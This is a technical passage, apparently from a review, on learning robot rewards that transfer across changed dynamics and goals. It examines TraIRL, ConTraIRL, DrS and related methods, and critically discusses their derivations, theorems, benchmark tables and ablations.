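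The discriminator is a network that approximates the best D. Training raises its average score on expert states and lowers it on learner states, while a penalty keeps its slope near 1. The penalty is 10 times the average of (slope − 1)², measured at random points on straight lines between expert and learner abstract states. All the source tasks share one discriminator. Its loss also trains the encoder, which pushes the encoder toward features that differ between experts and learners.

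### From discriminator to reward

The discriminator gives high scores where experts go, but those scores shift throughout training. Like GAIL's classifier, it also can no longer distinguish the learner from the expert once the two match. TraIRL therefore follows f-IRL in keeping a separate reward network rather than using the discriminator as the reward. This network is very small, with two hidden layers of 16 units, and its output lies between −1 and 1.

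Training this network requires knowing how a change in its weights θ would alter W₁. The expert's density is fixed, so only the learner's density responds. Under the maximum-entropy model with deterministic dynamics, the learner produces each possible run with probability proportional to exp(total reward of the run / α), where α is the weight on entropy. Raising the reward of one run makes it more frequent at the expense of the others. Differentiating gives, for each source,

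gradient of W₁ = −(1/αT) × cov(Σ D(z), Σ ∇R(z)).

The sums run over the T steps of a run, ∇R(z) measures how sensitive the reward at z is to each weight, and cov is the covariance across runs. Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction, so it raises the reward for whatever tends to accompany high discriminator scores.

A made-up example shows why summing this gradient over several sources helps. The reward is a weighted sum of two features, forward speed and sideways lean. The experts in both sources run at speed 5, with a lean of +1 in source 1 and −1 in source 2. Both learners move at speed 1 without leaning. The discriminator scores every expert state 1 and every learner state 0, and each batch is half expert and half learner.

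| Source | Covariance of score and speed | Covariance of score and lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Both | 2 | 0 |

With source 1 alone, the reward would learn to favour leaning to one side as well as speed. Adding the second source makes the two corrections for lean cancel, so only the weight on speed grows. But a neural network can compute more than a weighted sum, including the square of the lean, which is 1 for both experts and 0 for both learners. A reward for leaning in *either* direction would therefore survive, and it would favour the wrong gait in a target task where the best gait is upright.

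Half of each batch is expert data because learners seldom visit expert states early in training, so their runs alone would provide little information about those states. Ni and colleagues introduced this mixture and note that it biases the gradient until the learner's runs match the expert's.

The latest version of TraIRL, from December 2025, also computes the covariance state by state instead of between whole-run totals. This drops the terms that connect a state with the scores of states visited later in the run. The remaining terms train the reward network to follow the discriminator's scores. Gui and Doshi describe this as a kind of distillation, in which a small network learns the useful part of another.

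TraIRL's published derivation drops a minus sign between two steps, so implementing the gradient as printed would lower the reward in the states that experts prefer. The f-IRL formula correctly has no minus sign, because the function it uses in place of TraIRL's discriminator score falls as a state becomes more typical of the expert, whereas the discriminator score rises. Elsewhere in the paper, Gui and Doshi correctly describe the reward as maximising the covariance.

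### Training on the sources and then on the target

The full objective combines the VAE loss, the discriminator loss and the reward loss with equal weight. Each source task has its own learner policy, but all the learners train on the same reward. In each round, every learner collects runs in its own source task and adds them to a shared buffer that also holds the expert runs. The algorithm then draws batches of 256 states, takes ten update steps on the networks, and uses SAC to improve each learner on the current reward. It stops when the learners no longer improve.

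In the target task, the encoder and reward network both stay frozen. At each step, the new SAC policy receives the reward network's score for the abstract version of its state.

Gui and Doshi compared TraIRL with three other methods, none of which learns an abstraction. AIRL-ME extends AIRL to several environments by learning one shared reward and a separate shaping term for each source. RIME trains a policy to match experts under several dynamics at once. I2L, from Gangwani and Peng's *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020), keeps a buffer of runs and uses AIRL to train a policy to imitate them. It also reduces the Wasserstein distance between the states in the buffer and the expert's states.

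The table gives average true returns.

| Task | AIRL-ME | RIME | I2L | TraIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, rear leg disabled (source) | 4,015 | 4,272 | 4,396 | 4,404 | 5,052 |
| Half Cheetah, front leg disabled (source) | 3,905 | 4,129 | 4,519 | 4,359 | 5,499 |
| Half Cheetah, both legs working (target) | 3,726 | 4,061 | 4,513 | 5,835 | 6,420 |
| Ant, legs 1 and 2 disabled (source) | 2,390 | 2,682 | 2,831 | 2,714 | 3,312 |
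| Ant, legs 0 and 3 disabled (source) | 2,231 | 2,708 | 2,787 | 2,937 | 3,304 |
| Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled (target) | 2,098 | 2,191 | 2,585 | 2,918 | 3,369 |
| Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled (target) | 2,190 | 2,188 | 2,618 | 3,157 | 3,591 |

I2L and TraIRL perform about equally well on the source tasks. But on the intact Half Cheetah, TraIRL's reward produced 91 per cent of the expert's return and I2L's produced 70 per cent. I2L's return was almost the same as it had been with one leg disabled.

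The gap on the Ant is smaller, with TraIRL at 87 and 88 per cent of the expert's return and I2L at 77 and 73 per cent. These percentages overstate how well both methods did, because an Ant that stands still earns close to 1,000. Subtracting 1,000 from each return, including the expert's, lowers TraIRL to 81 and 83 per cent and I2L to 67 and 62 per cent.

The Ant targets are also fairly easy. Each target uses two legs that each worked in one of the sources, so the robot only has to use them in a new combination. TraIRL's reward failed when the target depended on a leg that neither source had used.

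### How much weight the comparison can bear

These results favour TraIRL, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Gui and Doshi ran the baselines at their default settings. They trained the RIME and I2L policies with PPO but used SAC, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, for TraIRL and the experts. I2L's good returns on the source tasks suggest that PPO was not a severe handicap. A more serious difference is that I2L was designed to train a policy directly in the new environment using the expert's states, not to produce a reward that still works after it is frozen.

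The published spreads, such as ±74 for TraIRL and ±66 for I2L on the intact Half Cheetah, measure variation across ten test episodes. Gui and Doshi found TraIRL's lead over I2L statistically significant (p < 0.01), but episodes of a finished policy vary much less than policies from separate training runs. The ±74 therefore doesn't show how much TraIRL's score of 5,835 would change if someone repeated the reward learning with a new random seed.

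An earlier version of the paper gives another reason for caution. In February 2025, Gui and Doshi reported a return of 4,746 for TraIRL on the intact Half Cheetah, which is 63 per cent of the expert's 7,590 and only slightly above I2L's 4,513, a figure that is the same in both versions. The reward network in the earlier version took the raw state as its input and used the abstraction only indirectly, through the discriminator. Changing the input to z could well explain the improvement, and if so it is good evidence for the abstraction. However, the expert's return also changed, while TraIRL's returns on the two sources are identical to two decimal places in both versions, though one would expect a different reward network to change them. The returns on the second Ant source are also the same in both versions, even though the disabled legs are 2 and 3 in the earlier version and 0 and 3 in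 the later one.

In the 2026 test on new combinations of dynamics and goal, however, TraIRL scored little more than half of the expert's return, while RIME scored 0.76 to 0.88 and a version of AIRL-ME 0.82 to 0.86. Gui and colleagues tuned every baseline in that test with the same search budget. Because the goal varied, this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it does suggest that TraIRL's lead is specific to changes in dynamics, and perhaps that tuning the baselines matters.

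### The transfer theorem

Gui and Doshi also give a theorem about when TraIRL's reward should transfer. It involves three abstract state densities. Let Eₜ be the density of an expert in the target, Eᵢ that of the expert in source i, and Lᵢ that of the learner that TraIRL trains in source i. W₁ obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one density to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly:

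W₁(Eₜ, Lᵢ) ≤ W₁(Eₜ, Eᵢ) + W₁(Eᵢ, Lᵢ).

The theorem has two conditions, which must hold for every source:

- W₁(Eₜ, Eᵢ) ≤ αε, so that experts in the source and the target behave similarly once the encoder has processed their states. This is *structural alignment*.
- W₁(Eᵢ, Lᵢ) ≤ (1 − α)ε, so that the learner in the source has come close to matching the expert there.

Here ε is a chosen tolerance, and α, a number between 0 and 1, divides it between the two conditions. If both conditions hold, the left-hand side of the inequality is at most ε, which is how Gui and Doshi define a transferable reward.

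The proof is correct, but that definition covers only the learner trained in the *source*, and an engineer needs a guarantee about a policy trained in the target. Consider again the cart that runs between a dock and a yard, this time with experts that always take the best action. In one source the green button leads to the dock, and in the other the red one does. In the target, the wrong button leads to a pit, where the true reward is −10. The source experts, source learners and target expert all start at the dock and stay there, so every distance in the theorem is zero and both conditions hold for any ε. But no source run visited a pit, so the learned reward there is arbitrary. If it is higher than the learned reward for the dock, a cart trained in the target on the learned reward drives into the pit.

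An uninformative abstraction also satisfies the theorem. If the encoder maps every state to the same z, all the densities are identical and every reward counts as transferable, even though a robot can't learn anything from a reward that is the same in every state. The VAE loss discourages this collapse during training, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

W₁ can bound performance under stronger assumptions. If the true reward depended only on z and changed by at most K for each unit of distance in z, then two policies whose densities were ε apart in W₁ would differ by at most Kε in average reward per step. Here, ε would be the distance between the target expert and a policy trained in the target on the frozen reward. The first assumption holds only roughly for the Ant, because its true reward includes a penalty on torque, which is not part of the state.

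The February 2025 version defined transferability by the density of the policy trained in the target. Its second condition required that policy to stay close to the source experts in the abstract space. An engineer can measure this without target demonstrations, though only after training in the target, and the measurement would have detected the failure in the example of the cart in the pit. The later version's second condition can be checked before any work in the target, but its conclusion no longer covers the policy trained there, which is the one that matters.

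In both versions, the first condition requires an expert in the target, which is normally missing. The source experts are only a partial substitute. By the triangle inequality, if the experts in two sources are 2 apart, any target expert must be at least 1 away from at least one of them. A large distance between sources is therefore a warning, but a small distance doesn't guarantee that the target is close, because both sources may be far from it in the same direction.

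Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define transfer by how well a policy trained on the learned reward performs under the true reward in the new dynamics, which is what an engineer cares about. But their theorems don't yet extend to continuous tasks, so neither account gives a usable guarantee for the Ant.

Gui and Doshi make another theoretical argument, building on AIRL's guarantee for decomposable dynamics. The guarantee doesn't apply when no state leads back to the starting state, because the starting state then has no link to the others. If the encoder gives the starting state the same z as the state after it, the abstract task has the missing link. This shows that a suitable abstraction could supply the link, but not that training will find such an abstraction or that the two merged states should have the same reward.

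### Measuring structural alignment

To check whether the first condition was plausible, Gui and Doshi trained experts in the targets, only for measurement, and estimated the distances between expert densities. The last two columns below show each distance divided by the distance between the two sources for the same robot.

| Pair of experts | Abstract | Raw | Abstract, relative | Raw, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
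| Half Cheetah: the two sources | 0.36 | 1.37 | 1 | 1 |
| Half Cheetah: rear disabled and target | 0.62 | 2.83 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Half Cheetah: front disabled and target | 0.55 | 2.10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ant: the two sources | 0.33 | 1.78 | 1 | 1 |
| Ant: legs 1, 2 and target 1, 3 | 0.71 | 2.82 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Ant: legs 1, 2 and target 0, 2 | 0.79 | 2.97 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Ant: legs 0, 3 and target 1, 3 | 0.81 | 3.00 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
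| Ant: legs 0, 3 and target 0, 2 | 0.75 | 2.89 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Every distance is three to six times smaller in the abstract space, which Gui and Doshi take as evidence that the abstraction brings the tasks together. But W₁ has units, and the two spaces have different ones. Halving every number in z would halve all the abstract distances, yet the decoders, the discriminator and the reward network could compensate by doubling their inputs, leaving the robot's behaviour and the quality of the transfer unchanged.

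The KL term in the VAE loss limits this freedom by drawing z towards a variance of 1, but raw states have no such limit, and they mix positions, angles and velocities with very different ranges. The distance between two densities also grows with the square root of the number of dimensions if they differ by the same amount in each dimension. Going from 27 dimensions to 16, or from 17 to 10, would by itself shrink the distance by about a quarter.

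The relative distances remove the effect of a uniform change of scale. On this measure, the Half Cheetah's target moves closer to one source and stays the same distance from the other. The Ant's targets move further away, from about 1.6 times the distance between the sources to more than twice that distance. This doesn't prove that the abstraction made alignment worse. The encoder trained on the two sources, so it may have pulled them together more than it pulled in a target it had never processed, which would increase the target's relative distance. Still, the reduction from 2.83 to 0.62 doesn't by itself show that alignment improved.

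A better comparison for the 0.62 gap between source and target would be the distance between an expert and a poor policy in the same abstract space. If a robot that barely moves were 6 units from the expert, the gap would be negligible. If it were 0.7 units away, the abstraction would hardly distinguish a change of task from a failure to run. Gui and Doshi don't report this distance. They also don't report the distance between learner and expert in the second condition, so the published figures can't be added up to get ε.

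The estimates may also be too low for pairs that include a target. They come from a discriminator trained on expert runs from the two sources, and a discriminator that isn't the best one for a given pair underestimates that pair's distance.

Gui and Doshi also plotted samples of states with t-SNE, a technique for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions so that neighbours stay together. The two source tasks form separate clusters in the raw plots but mix in the abstract plots, where experts and learners remain apart. This is the method's aim, and it partly answers the worry about scale, because uniform shrinking wouldn't mix two clusters. But the plots contain only source tasks, so they provide no evidence about alignment with a target.

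### Which parts of the method matter

An ablation, which removes one component at a time and repeats the training, gives more direct evidence for the abstraction. Removing the VAE loss cut the Half Cheetah's target return to 1,084, while its source returns stayed near 4,100. Without that loss, the encoder is trained only to help separate experts from learners on the source tasks, so it can use any feature that does so. One such feature could be a particular posture of the disabled robots, which a robot with two working legs may never adopt.

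Removing the VAE loss takes away both the reconstruction term and the pull towards a standard normal distribution, and either could account for the difference. The experiment doesn't test whether separate decoders are better than a shared one.

Removing the discriminator loss or the reward loss led to returns between −118 and −189 on all three tasks. These failures provide little evidence about transfer in particular, because both losses are necessary for learning any reward at all. The reward network has no meaningful signal to learn from if the discriminator never trains, and the learners optimize random scores if the reward network never trains.

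Gui and Doshi also examined which parts of the robot's state the encoder responds to most. They took states from the training buffer and made two copies of each, raising one number by 1 in the first copy and lowering the same number by 1 in the second. They then encoded both copies and calculated the cosine similarity of the encodings, which measures how closely their directions match. A low similarity means the encoder is sensitive to that number.

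For the Ant, the lowest similarity was always at the torso's forward velocity. For the Half Cheetah, it was at the forward velocity of the robot's front tip. The true reward function mainly rewards forward speed in both robots, and forward speed means the same thing whichever legs are disabled. This supports the explanation that TraIRL's reward transfers because its features emphasise speed over gait details.

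The test has some weaknesses. A change of 1 is large for a joint angle in radians and small for a joint velocity, so the results for the two aren't directly comparable. Raising one number alone can also produce a state that no real robot would enter, where the encoder's output may mean little. Most importantly, the test measures how the encoder responds, not how the reward does. An encoder that is most sensitive to speed can still pass on leg positions, and the reward network may use them. Applying the same changes and recording how the reward responds would be a more direct check and would require no new training.

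## Deciding what the shared features should keep

An abstraction that keeps too much of the source tasks carries details specific to them, such as the leg angles of a particular gait, into the target task. If it discards too much, the reward no longer distinguishes good behaviour from bad. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLongR*, give an example of this in which a robot has to open a drawer, put an object inside and close it. The closed drawer looks the same with or without the object inside, so a reward based only on the current image is just as high for closing an empty drawer.

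How much the shared features should keep depends on how the tasks differ. The single encoder in TraIRL, from Gui and Doshi, works when every expert runs forward and only the legs differ. If one expert runs forward and another backward, the direction of the torso becomes part of the goal. An encoder that maps both experts to similar features loses that direction, but separating them may also preserve their gaits. This conflict probably explains TraIRL's poor scores when both dynamics and goals varied.

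### Separate encoders for dynamics and goal

ConTraIRL, developed by Gui and colleagues, learns two sets of features. Its dynamics encoder reduces each state to four numbers, which should capture how an expert moves under given dynamics, regardless of the goal. Its goal encoder reduces each state to two numbers, which should capture what pursuing a given goal looks like under any dynamics.

Each encoder receives the robot's state and a label for its own factor, such as "only the rear leg works". A small extra network turns the label into weights for the encoder's first layer, so the encoder can process the same state differently under different dynamics. The encoders output vectors, called codes, of length at most 1. The dot product of two codes therefore lies between −1 and 1 and measures their similarity.

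Every state also needs a *phase label*, which places it in one of 20 stages of the behaviour. A rule written before training assigns the phase from quantities such as joint positions, velocities and elapsed time. Different dynamics need different rules, because an Ant with one working leg moves differently from an intact Ant at the same stage. Training uses the phase label to decide which states to compare, but the encoders don't receive it as input.

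### A small grid of tasks

ConTraIRL combines the dynamics of one source with the goal of another. Its *source-support* condition requires one source that has the target's dynamics but a different goal, and another that has the target's goal but different dynamics.

The grid below is one corner of the Half Cheetah benchmark.

| | Goal 1: run forward | Goal 2: run backward |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics A: only the rear leg works | source | **target** |
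| Dynamics B: only the front leg works | source | source |

For the target A2, the sources A1 and B2 already satisfy the condition. But they differ in both dynamics and goal, so neither factor stays the same while the other changes. An encoder trained on those two alone could learn to recognise each source as a whole. With B1 added, comparing B1 and B2 shows what stays the same under dynamics B when the goal changes, and comparing A1 and B1 shows what stays the same in running forward when the working leg changes.

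Source support is therefore a weaker condition than the training needs. For example, in the benchmark for the Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot with two joints, the three sources are swimming backward with joint 1, forward with joint 2 and backward with both. Every target satisfies source support, but no dynamics setting appears in the sources with both goals. The sources alone can't teach the dynamics encoder to ignore the goal, so it has to learn this from expert states in the target.

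### Two losses and a reward

The first loss compares pairs of expert states. For the dynamics encoder, two states match if they share the same dynamics and phase, and training deliberately includes matching pairs with different goals. With z and z′ as the codes of the two states, the loss is

- 1 − z·z′ for a matching pair,
- max(0, z·z′ − 0.1) for any other pair.

A matching pair with a similarity of 0.8 has a loss of 0.2, and so does a non-matching pair with a similarity of 0.3. The goal encoder uses the same formula, but its matching pairs have the same goal and phase. In the grid, a state halfway through B1 and a state halfway through B2 match for the dynamics encoder but not for the goal encoder.

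The second loss separates experts from the policies in training. For each encoder, it takes two expert codes z and z′ and several learner codes u₁, u₂ and so on, all with the same phase and the same value of that encoder's factor. It then minimises

−log [exp(z·z′/τ) / (exp(z·z′/τ) + Σ exp(z·uₖ/τ))],

where τ is 0.07. The fraction is the probability of picking the expert's code out of a line-up on the basis of its similarity to z. If z′ is more similar to z than a learner's code is by 0.1, it is about four times as likely to be picked as that code.

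The reward for a state s is the sum of two similarities:

r(s) = Φ_d(s)·m_d + Φ_g(s)·m_g.

Here Φ_d and Φ_g are the two encoders, m_d is the average code of source experts with the same dynamics as the target at the same phase, and m_g is the corresponding average for source experts with the same goal. For the target A2, m_d comes from A1 and m_g from B2. With made-up numbers, a robot running backward on its rear leg might score 0.9 on both similarities, for a reward of 1.8. A robot that copied A1 and ran forward might score 0.9 on dynamics and 0.1 on the goal, for a reward of 1.0.

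SAC trains a policy on this reward in every task while the encoders keep changing. The policies raise their similarity to the experts, and the second loss lowers that similarity again by exposing the remaining differences.

Gui and colleagues prove that the largest reward gap the encoders can open between experts and learners is at least a quarter of the sum of two total variation distances, one for each factor, and at most twice that sum. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of states, so here it measures how differently experts and learners distribute their visits to states. Closing the gap therefore makes the learner visit the same states as the experts it is compared with.

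This would be the wrong outcome in the target, because the A1 expert runs forward and a good A2 policy has to run backward. The extension to targets therefore assumes that each encoder completely ignores the other factor and that some policy can match both averages at once. Another step links the second loss to the reward gap using an approximation that is accurate only when the similarities being compared differ by much less than 0.07.

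The trained encoders don't quite meet the first assumption. Gui and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict the labels from the codes. The classifiers identified the goal from the dynamics code 43.6 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing, and the dynamics from the goal code 34.5 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent. They identified each code's own factor at least 94.8 per cent of the time, but that is less informative because each encoder receives its own factor's label as an input. Gui and colleagues attribute the leakage to the 0.1 margin in the first loss. That explanation is doubtful because the margin applies only to non-matching pairs, while the leakage suggests that matching pairs with different goals still get slightly different codes.

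### Target anchors

Even when each factor appears in the sources, combining the factors can take the robot into states that no source expert visited. ConTraIRL addresses this with *target anchors*, a random sample of states from one expert run in the target, with phase labels but no actions. The first loss pairs each A2 anchor with A1 states at the same phase for the dynamics encoder, and with B2 states for the goal encoder. Training moves the codes of real target states towards the averages that define the reward.

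The table shows how the number of anchors affects returns on the Half Cheetah targets, measured as a fraction of the expert's return. PCIL is an imitation method that rewards a state for its similarity to expert states, and SFM is successor feature matching.

| Share of one target run used as anchors | ConTraIRL | PCIL | SFM | TraIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
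| 5% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Without anchors, every method fails. If the expert's run lasts the full 1,000 steps, the 20 per cent used as anchors is about 200 states, or an average of ten per phase. Using half as many nearly halves ConTraIRL's score. The published comparisons don't include a useful control, a policy trained from the 200 anchors with no source tasks, so it is unclear how much of the 0.95 depends on the sources.

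ConTraIRL trains a policy in the target alongside the encoders and needs anchors as well as dynamics, goal and phase labels, so it is not a zero-shot method. Because the reward keeps changing while the target policy learns from it, the results don't show that a new policy could learn from the finished reward. Each new target requires another joint training run, which took 16 hours for the Half Cheetah and 26 for the Ant on one desktop computer.

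Dynamics labels may be easier to get than phase labels. Gui and colleagues recovered the correct dynamics label for 95.6 per cent of expert runs by clustering joint readings, although they had to know the number of settings and be able to take random actions in each. They have no equivalent method for phase labels, and they note that 20 ordered stages may be a poor fit for cyclic behaviour or tasks where progress can go backwards.

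### Results on unseen combinations

The main test used 20 per cent anchors and one full expert run from each source. The Half Cheetah and the two-legged Walker each had nine sources and three targets, the Ant had 44 and 12, and the Swimmer had three sources and three targets. Scores are again fractions of the expert's return.

| Method | Ant | Half Cheetah | Walker | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
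| ConTraIRL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| PCIL | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| SFM | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| TraIRL | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| ConTraIRL without phase matching | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 | – |
| ConTraIRL with a single encoder | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.58 | – |

When the goal was fixed and only the dynamics varied, ConTraIRL scored 0.97 on all four robots, matching TraIRL. The extra encoder therefore does not help when the tasks share a goal.

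Merging the two encoders was especially damaging on the Ant. The score of 0.27 corresponds to a return of about 920, less than an Ant earns by standing still under the usual reward. But PCIL and SFM also use a single representation of dynamics and goal, and they scored 0.88 to 0.92. The experiment therefore shows only that ConTraIRL's own losses need two encoders. ConTraIRL's lead over the better of those two methods is only 0.03 to 0.07.

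Experiments with a simulated assistive arm provide stronger evidence for separating the factors. Gui and colleagues combined three tasks (feeding, giving a drink and scratching an itch) with ten positions of a pillar that the arm had to avoid. On unseen combinations, ConTraIRL succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for SFM, 25 per cent for PCIL and 4 per cent for TraIRL. Its lead over SFM in normalised return was smaller, at 0.70 to 0.61.

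### Rewards built on task stages

ConTraIRL's phase labels only determine which states to compare. An earlier approach, from Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, makes the stages of a task part of the reward. In a task where an arm moves an object to a goal, simple yes-or-no tests detect whether the gripper holds the object, whether the object is within 2.5 cm of the goal and whether everything has stopped moving. In stage k, the reward for reaching state s is

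k + ⅓ tanh Dₖ(s),

where Dₖ is a classifier trained to separate attempts that got past stage k from attempts that didn't. Rewards in stage 1 lie between 0.67 and 1.33 and those in stage 2 between 1.67 and 2.33, so reaching a later stage always pays more. Unlike GAIL's classifier, Dₖ stays useful as the learner improves, because successes and failures remain different.

Mu and colleagues then used the learned rewards to train new policies from scratch on items that the reward learning had not included. The number of objects rose from 74 to about 1,600, taps from 10 to 50, and cabinet doors from 4 to 6. For the objects and taps, the learned reward did about as well as the benchmark's hand-written one. The method needs no demonstrations from the target task, but the stage tests have to work there and success has to mean the same thing as in the source task, so the method doesn't address a change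 of goal.

With DrS, an engineer writes the tests that specify what the reward must keep. Writing them can take much less work than writing a full reward. For the cabinet doors, the tests took seven lines of code, while the hand-written reward took over 100 lines and more than a month of work.

Later researchers have mostly tried to remove the hand-written tests. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) infers the stage from video. The team trained a reward on opening a door and on opening and closing a drawer, then reused it unchanged for closing a door and closing a window. With the reused reward, policies learned as well as, or better than, those whose reward came from the target task itself. However, the reward did not reliably detect small changes, such as a table leg turning as it screws in, which suggests that its image features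 discard too much detail to capture them.

*SARM* (2025) relies on annotations of the subtasks in each demonstration. Its successor, *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), replaces task-specific stages with 21 basic actions, such as pulling and pouring, that recur across tasks. Removing the part that recognises these actions raised the error in estimating progress from 0.020 to 0.034, but it also removed the separate processing for different groups of actions. Removing only that processing raised the error to 0.026, so recognising the actions accounts for only part of the gain. The list of actions comes from two-armed robots working at a table, and other kinds of robot would need a new one.

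In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to divide demonstration videos into stages. They also add a separate check that the gripper is holding the object. The image features had lost this small detail, so without the check the reward moved on to the next stage too early, and the robot often moved its empty gripper to the goal.

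*GORDON* (2026) drops the appearance of objects but keeps their identities and spatial relations. Its reward rises in steps as a long task progresses, even without labeled stages. However, a single reward for the whole task is generally not enough to train a policy on long tasks.

To solve the empty-drawer problem, Chen, Cao and colleagues give the reward a memory of what the robot has already done. They train it partly on demonstrations with two segments swapped, setting the desired reward to zero from the first misplaced segment onwards. On 18 simulated tasks left out of the reward's initial training, policies succeeded 31.8 per cent of the time, 9.2 percentage points above the best rival method. These policies started from demonstrations of the target tasks, and the reward could change after repeated failures, so this transfer also relied on help from the target tasks.

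Shared features that record the order of steps may again keep too much. The order matters for the drawer, but a robot can lay a table in many orders, and a reward trained on such features may penalise a valid order that the demonstrations didn't use. Yang and colleagues' method has a similar weakness on tasks whose stages can be done in a different order.

### Telling the two errors apart

High source returns with low target returns usually mean that the features are too specific. Mu and colleagues found this pattern in two simplified versions of DrS, one with a single classifier for the whole task and one that combined GAIL's reward with the stage number. Both did about as well as the full method on the training objects, but neither reward could train a policy on new objects. TraIRL showed the same pattern without its reconstruction loss.

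If returns are low on the source tasks too, the reward may distinguish too little between states. In the same experiments, a method that learned only to separate finished states from all others never succeeded, even on the training objects. Mu and colleagues suspect that it gave nearly every early state the same low score. Poor optimisation can also cause low returns everywhere, so an engineer should first rule that out by training on the true rewards.

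Features that are too general can also produce high source returns and low target returns if they omit information that matters only in the target. For example, if the object is already in the drawer in every source task, rewarding a closed drawer is sufficient. The same reward fails in a target task where the robot must put the object in, because the robot can earn it by closing an empty drawer.

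An engineer can distinguish this case from features that are too specific by comparing the target policy's true return with its return under the learned reward. A robot that closes empty drawers gets a high learned reward but a low true return. With features that are too specific, both are often low, because the target robot can't reach the states with high learned reward. The engineer can also check by using the learned reward to score a few expert states from the target.

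| Source return | Target return | Learned reward for expert states in the target | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Much lower than for source experts | Too specific |
| High | Low | High, but no higher than for the failing policy | Too general for the target |
| Low | Low | About the same as for the failing policy | Too general for the sources too |

ConTraIRL's published tables give only target returns, so we can't tell from them whether the single encoder scored 0.27 on the Ant because it kept the leg angles or because it lost the direction of travel. One code can do both, so both errors may have occurred. Changing the size of the code would not reliably fix this, because a smaller code may lose more of the direction and a larger one may keep more of the gait.

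## Balancing the source tasks and avoiding overfitting to one

A learned reward is sometimes too specific to one source task because that task influenced it more than the others did. This *source imbalance* can arise when that task has more data, larger losses or greater difficulty. Gui and Doshi tested the extreme case, a single source, on the Half Cheetah. They learned a separate reward from each version of the robot, then used each reward to train new policies in all three versions. The table gives the true returns, with the share of the expert's return in brackets. The last row repeats TraIRL's result with two sources.

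| Reward learned from | Rear leg disabled | Front leg disabled | Both legs working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear leg disabled | 4,867 (96%) | 533 (10%) | 3,159 (49%) |
| Front leg disabled | 832 (16%) | 5,319 (97%) | 3,352 (52%) |
| Both legs working | 2,684 (53%) | 3,018 (55%) | 6,212 (97%) |
| Rear disabled and front disabled | 4,404 (87%) | 4,359 (79%) | 5,835 (91%) |

A reward learned from a single source task works almost perfectly on that task and poorly on the others. The front-disabled reward earned 832 on the rear-disabled robot, and the rear-disabled reward earned 533 on the front-disabled robot, but those returns varied by 300 to 450 between test episodes, so the difference may be noise. The advantage of the intact robot's reward is clearer. It earned over half of the expert's return on either damaged robot, probably because an intact expert uses both legs. If an engineer can use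 only one source task and doesn't know which leg will fail, the intact robot is the best choice.

Sharing a reward can also reduce performance on the source tasks. When Gui and Doshi learned one reward from both damaged robots, the return fell from 96 to 87 per cent of the expert's with the rear leg disabled, and from 97 to 79 per cent with the front leg disabled. The second drop is about twice as large, which could reflect a mild imbalance between the sources, or the shared reward could suit one gait better than the other.

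### Variety with the same amount of data

More data from a single source doesn't solve the problem. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a simulated arm in Meta-World, a benchmark of tasks such as closing a drawer and pressing a button. It split the reward into a known part for completing the task and an unknown "common-sense" part for how the arm should behave meanwhile. The common-sense part rewarded moving the gripper at a set speed in one version and taking actions of a set total size in the other. Neither depends on the task, so both should transfer easily.

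Glazer and colleagues add the known task reward to a shared learned network inside AIRL's classifier, so the network has to learn only the common-sense part of the reward. They first trained it on 60,000 expert runs of one task with one target position. The policy trained alongside the reward learned the right speed, but a new policy trained on the frozen reward did not, even with the same task and target. The learned and true rewards had a correlation of only 0.18. Glazer and colleagues point out that IRL methods of this kind update the reward and the policy in turn, so nothing guarantees that the final reward can train a policy from scratch.

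The next experiment used 10,000 runs from each of five target positions, slightly less data in total. New policies now reached 82 to 93 per cent of the desired speed at unseen positions in the same task, but only 20 to 50 per cent in other tasks. In a later experiment on a different task, an arm trained with no common-sense reward reached about 40 per cent, so the learned reward probably contributed almost nothing to the other tasks.

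Transfer to an unseen task worked once the demonstrations covered six tasks with five targets each. The gripper's average speed was 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 without a common-sense reward, and the correlation between the learned and true rewards rose to 0.88. The move to six tasks may have added data as well as variety. The earlier move from one target to five added variety without adding data, so it is the clearest evidence here that variety matters more than volume.

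Varying the source tasks helped only because the method kept their differing goals out of the shared reward. Glazer and colleagues ran a multi-task version of AIRL that had to learn each task's whole reward. It completed the unseen task only 64 to 68 per cent of the time, despite receiving demonstrations of it, and followed the common-sense rules less closely than an arm with no such reward.

*Generalize and Guide* (2026) addresses navigation and manipulation tasks where a few demonstrations of the new task are available. It combines a multi-task classifier that recognises expert behaviour across task variations with a second reward that guides the robot when it is far from anything an expert did. The combination had the highest mean success rate on eight of nine tasks.

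### How one source comes to dominate

TraIRL's training objective adds up the losses from all the sources without weighting them. An invented example with two sources shows what can go wrong. A single number, w, sets how much the reward favours leaning left (positive) or right (negative). The experts in source 1 lean left and those in source 2 lean right, and the reward that would transfer has w = 0. The losses are

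- source 1: 9(w − 1)²
- source 2: (w + 1)².

The sum of the two squared terms is smallest at w = 0.8, so the reward strongly favours the lean from source 1. If the two squares had equal coefficients, the minimum would be at w = 0.

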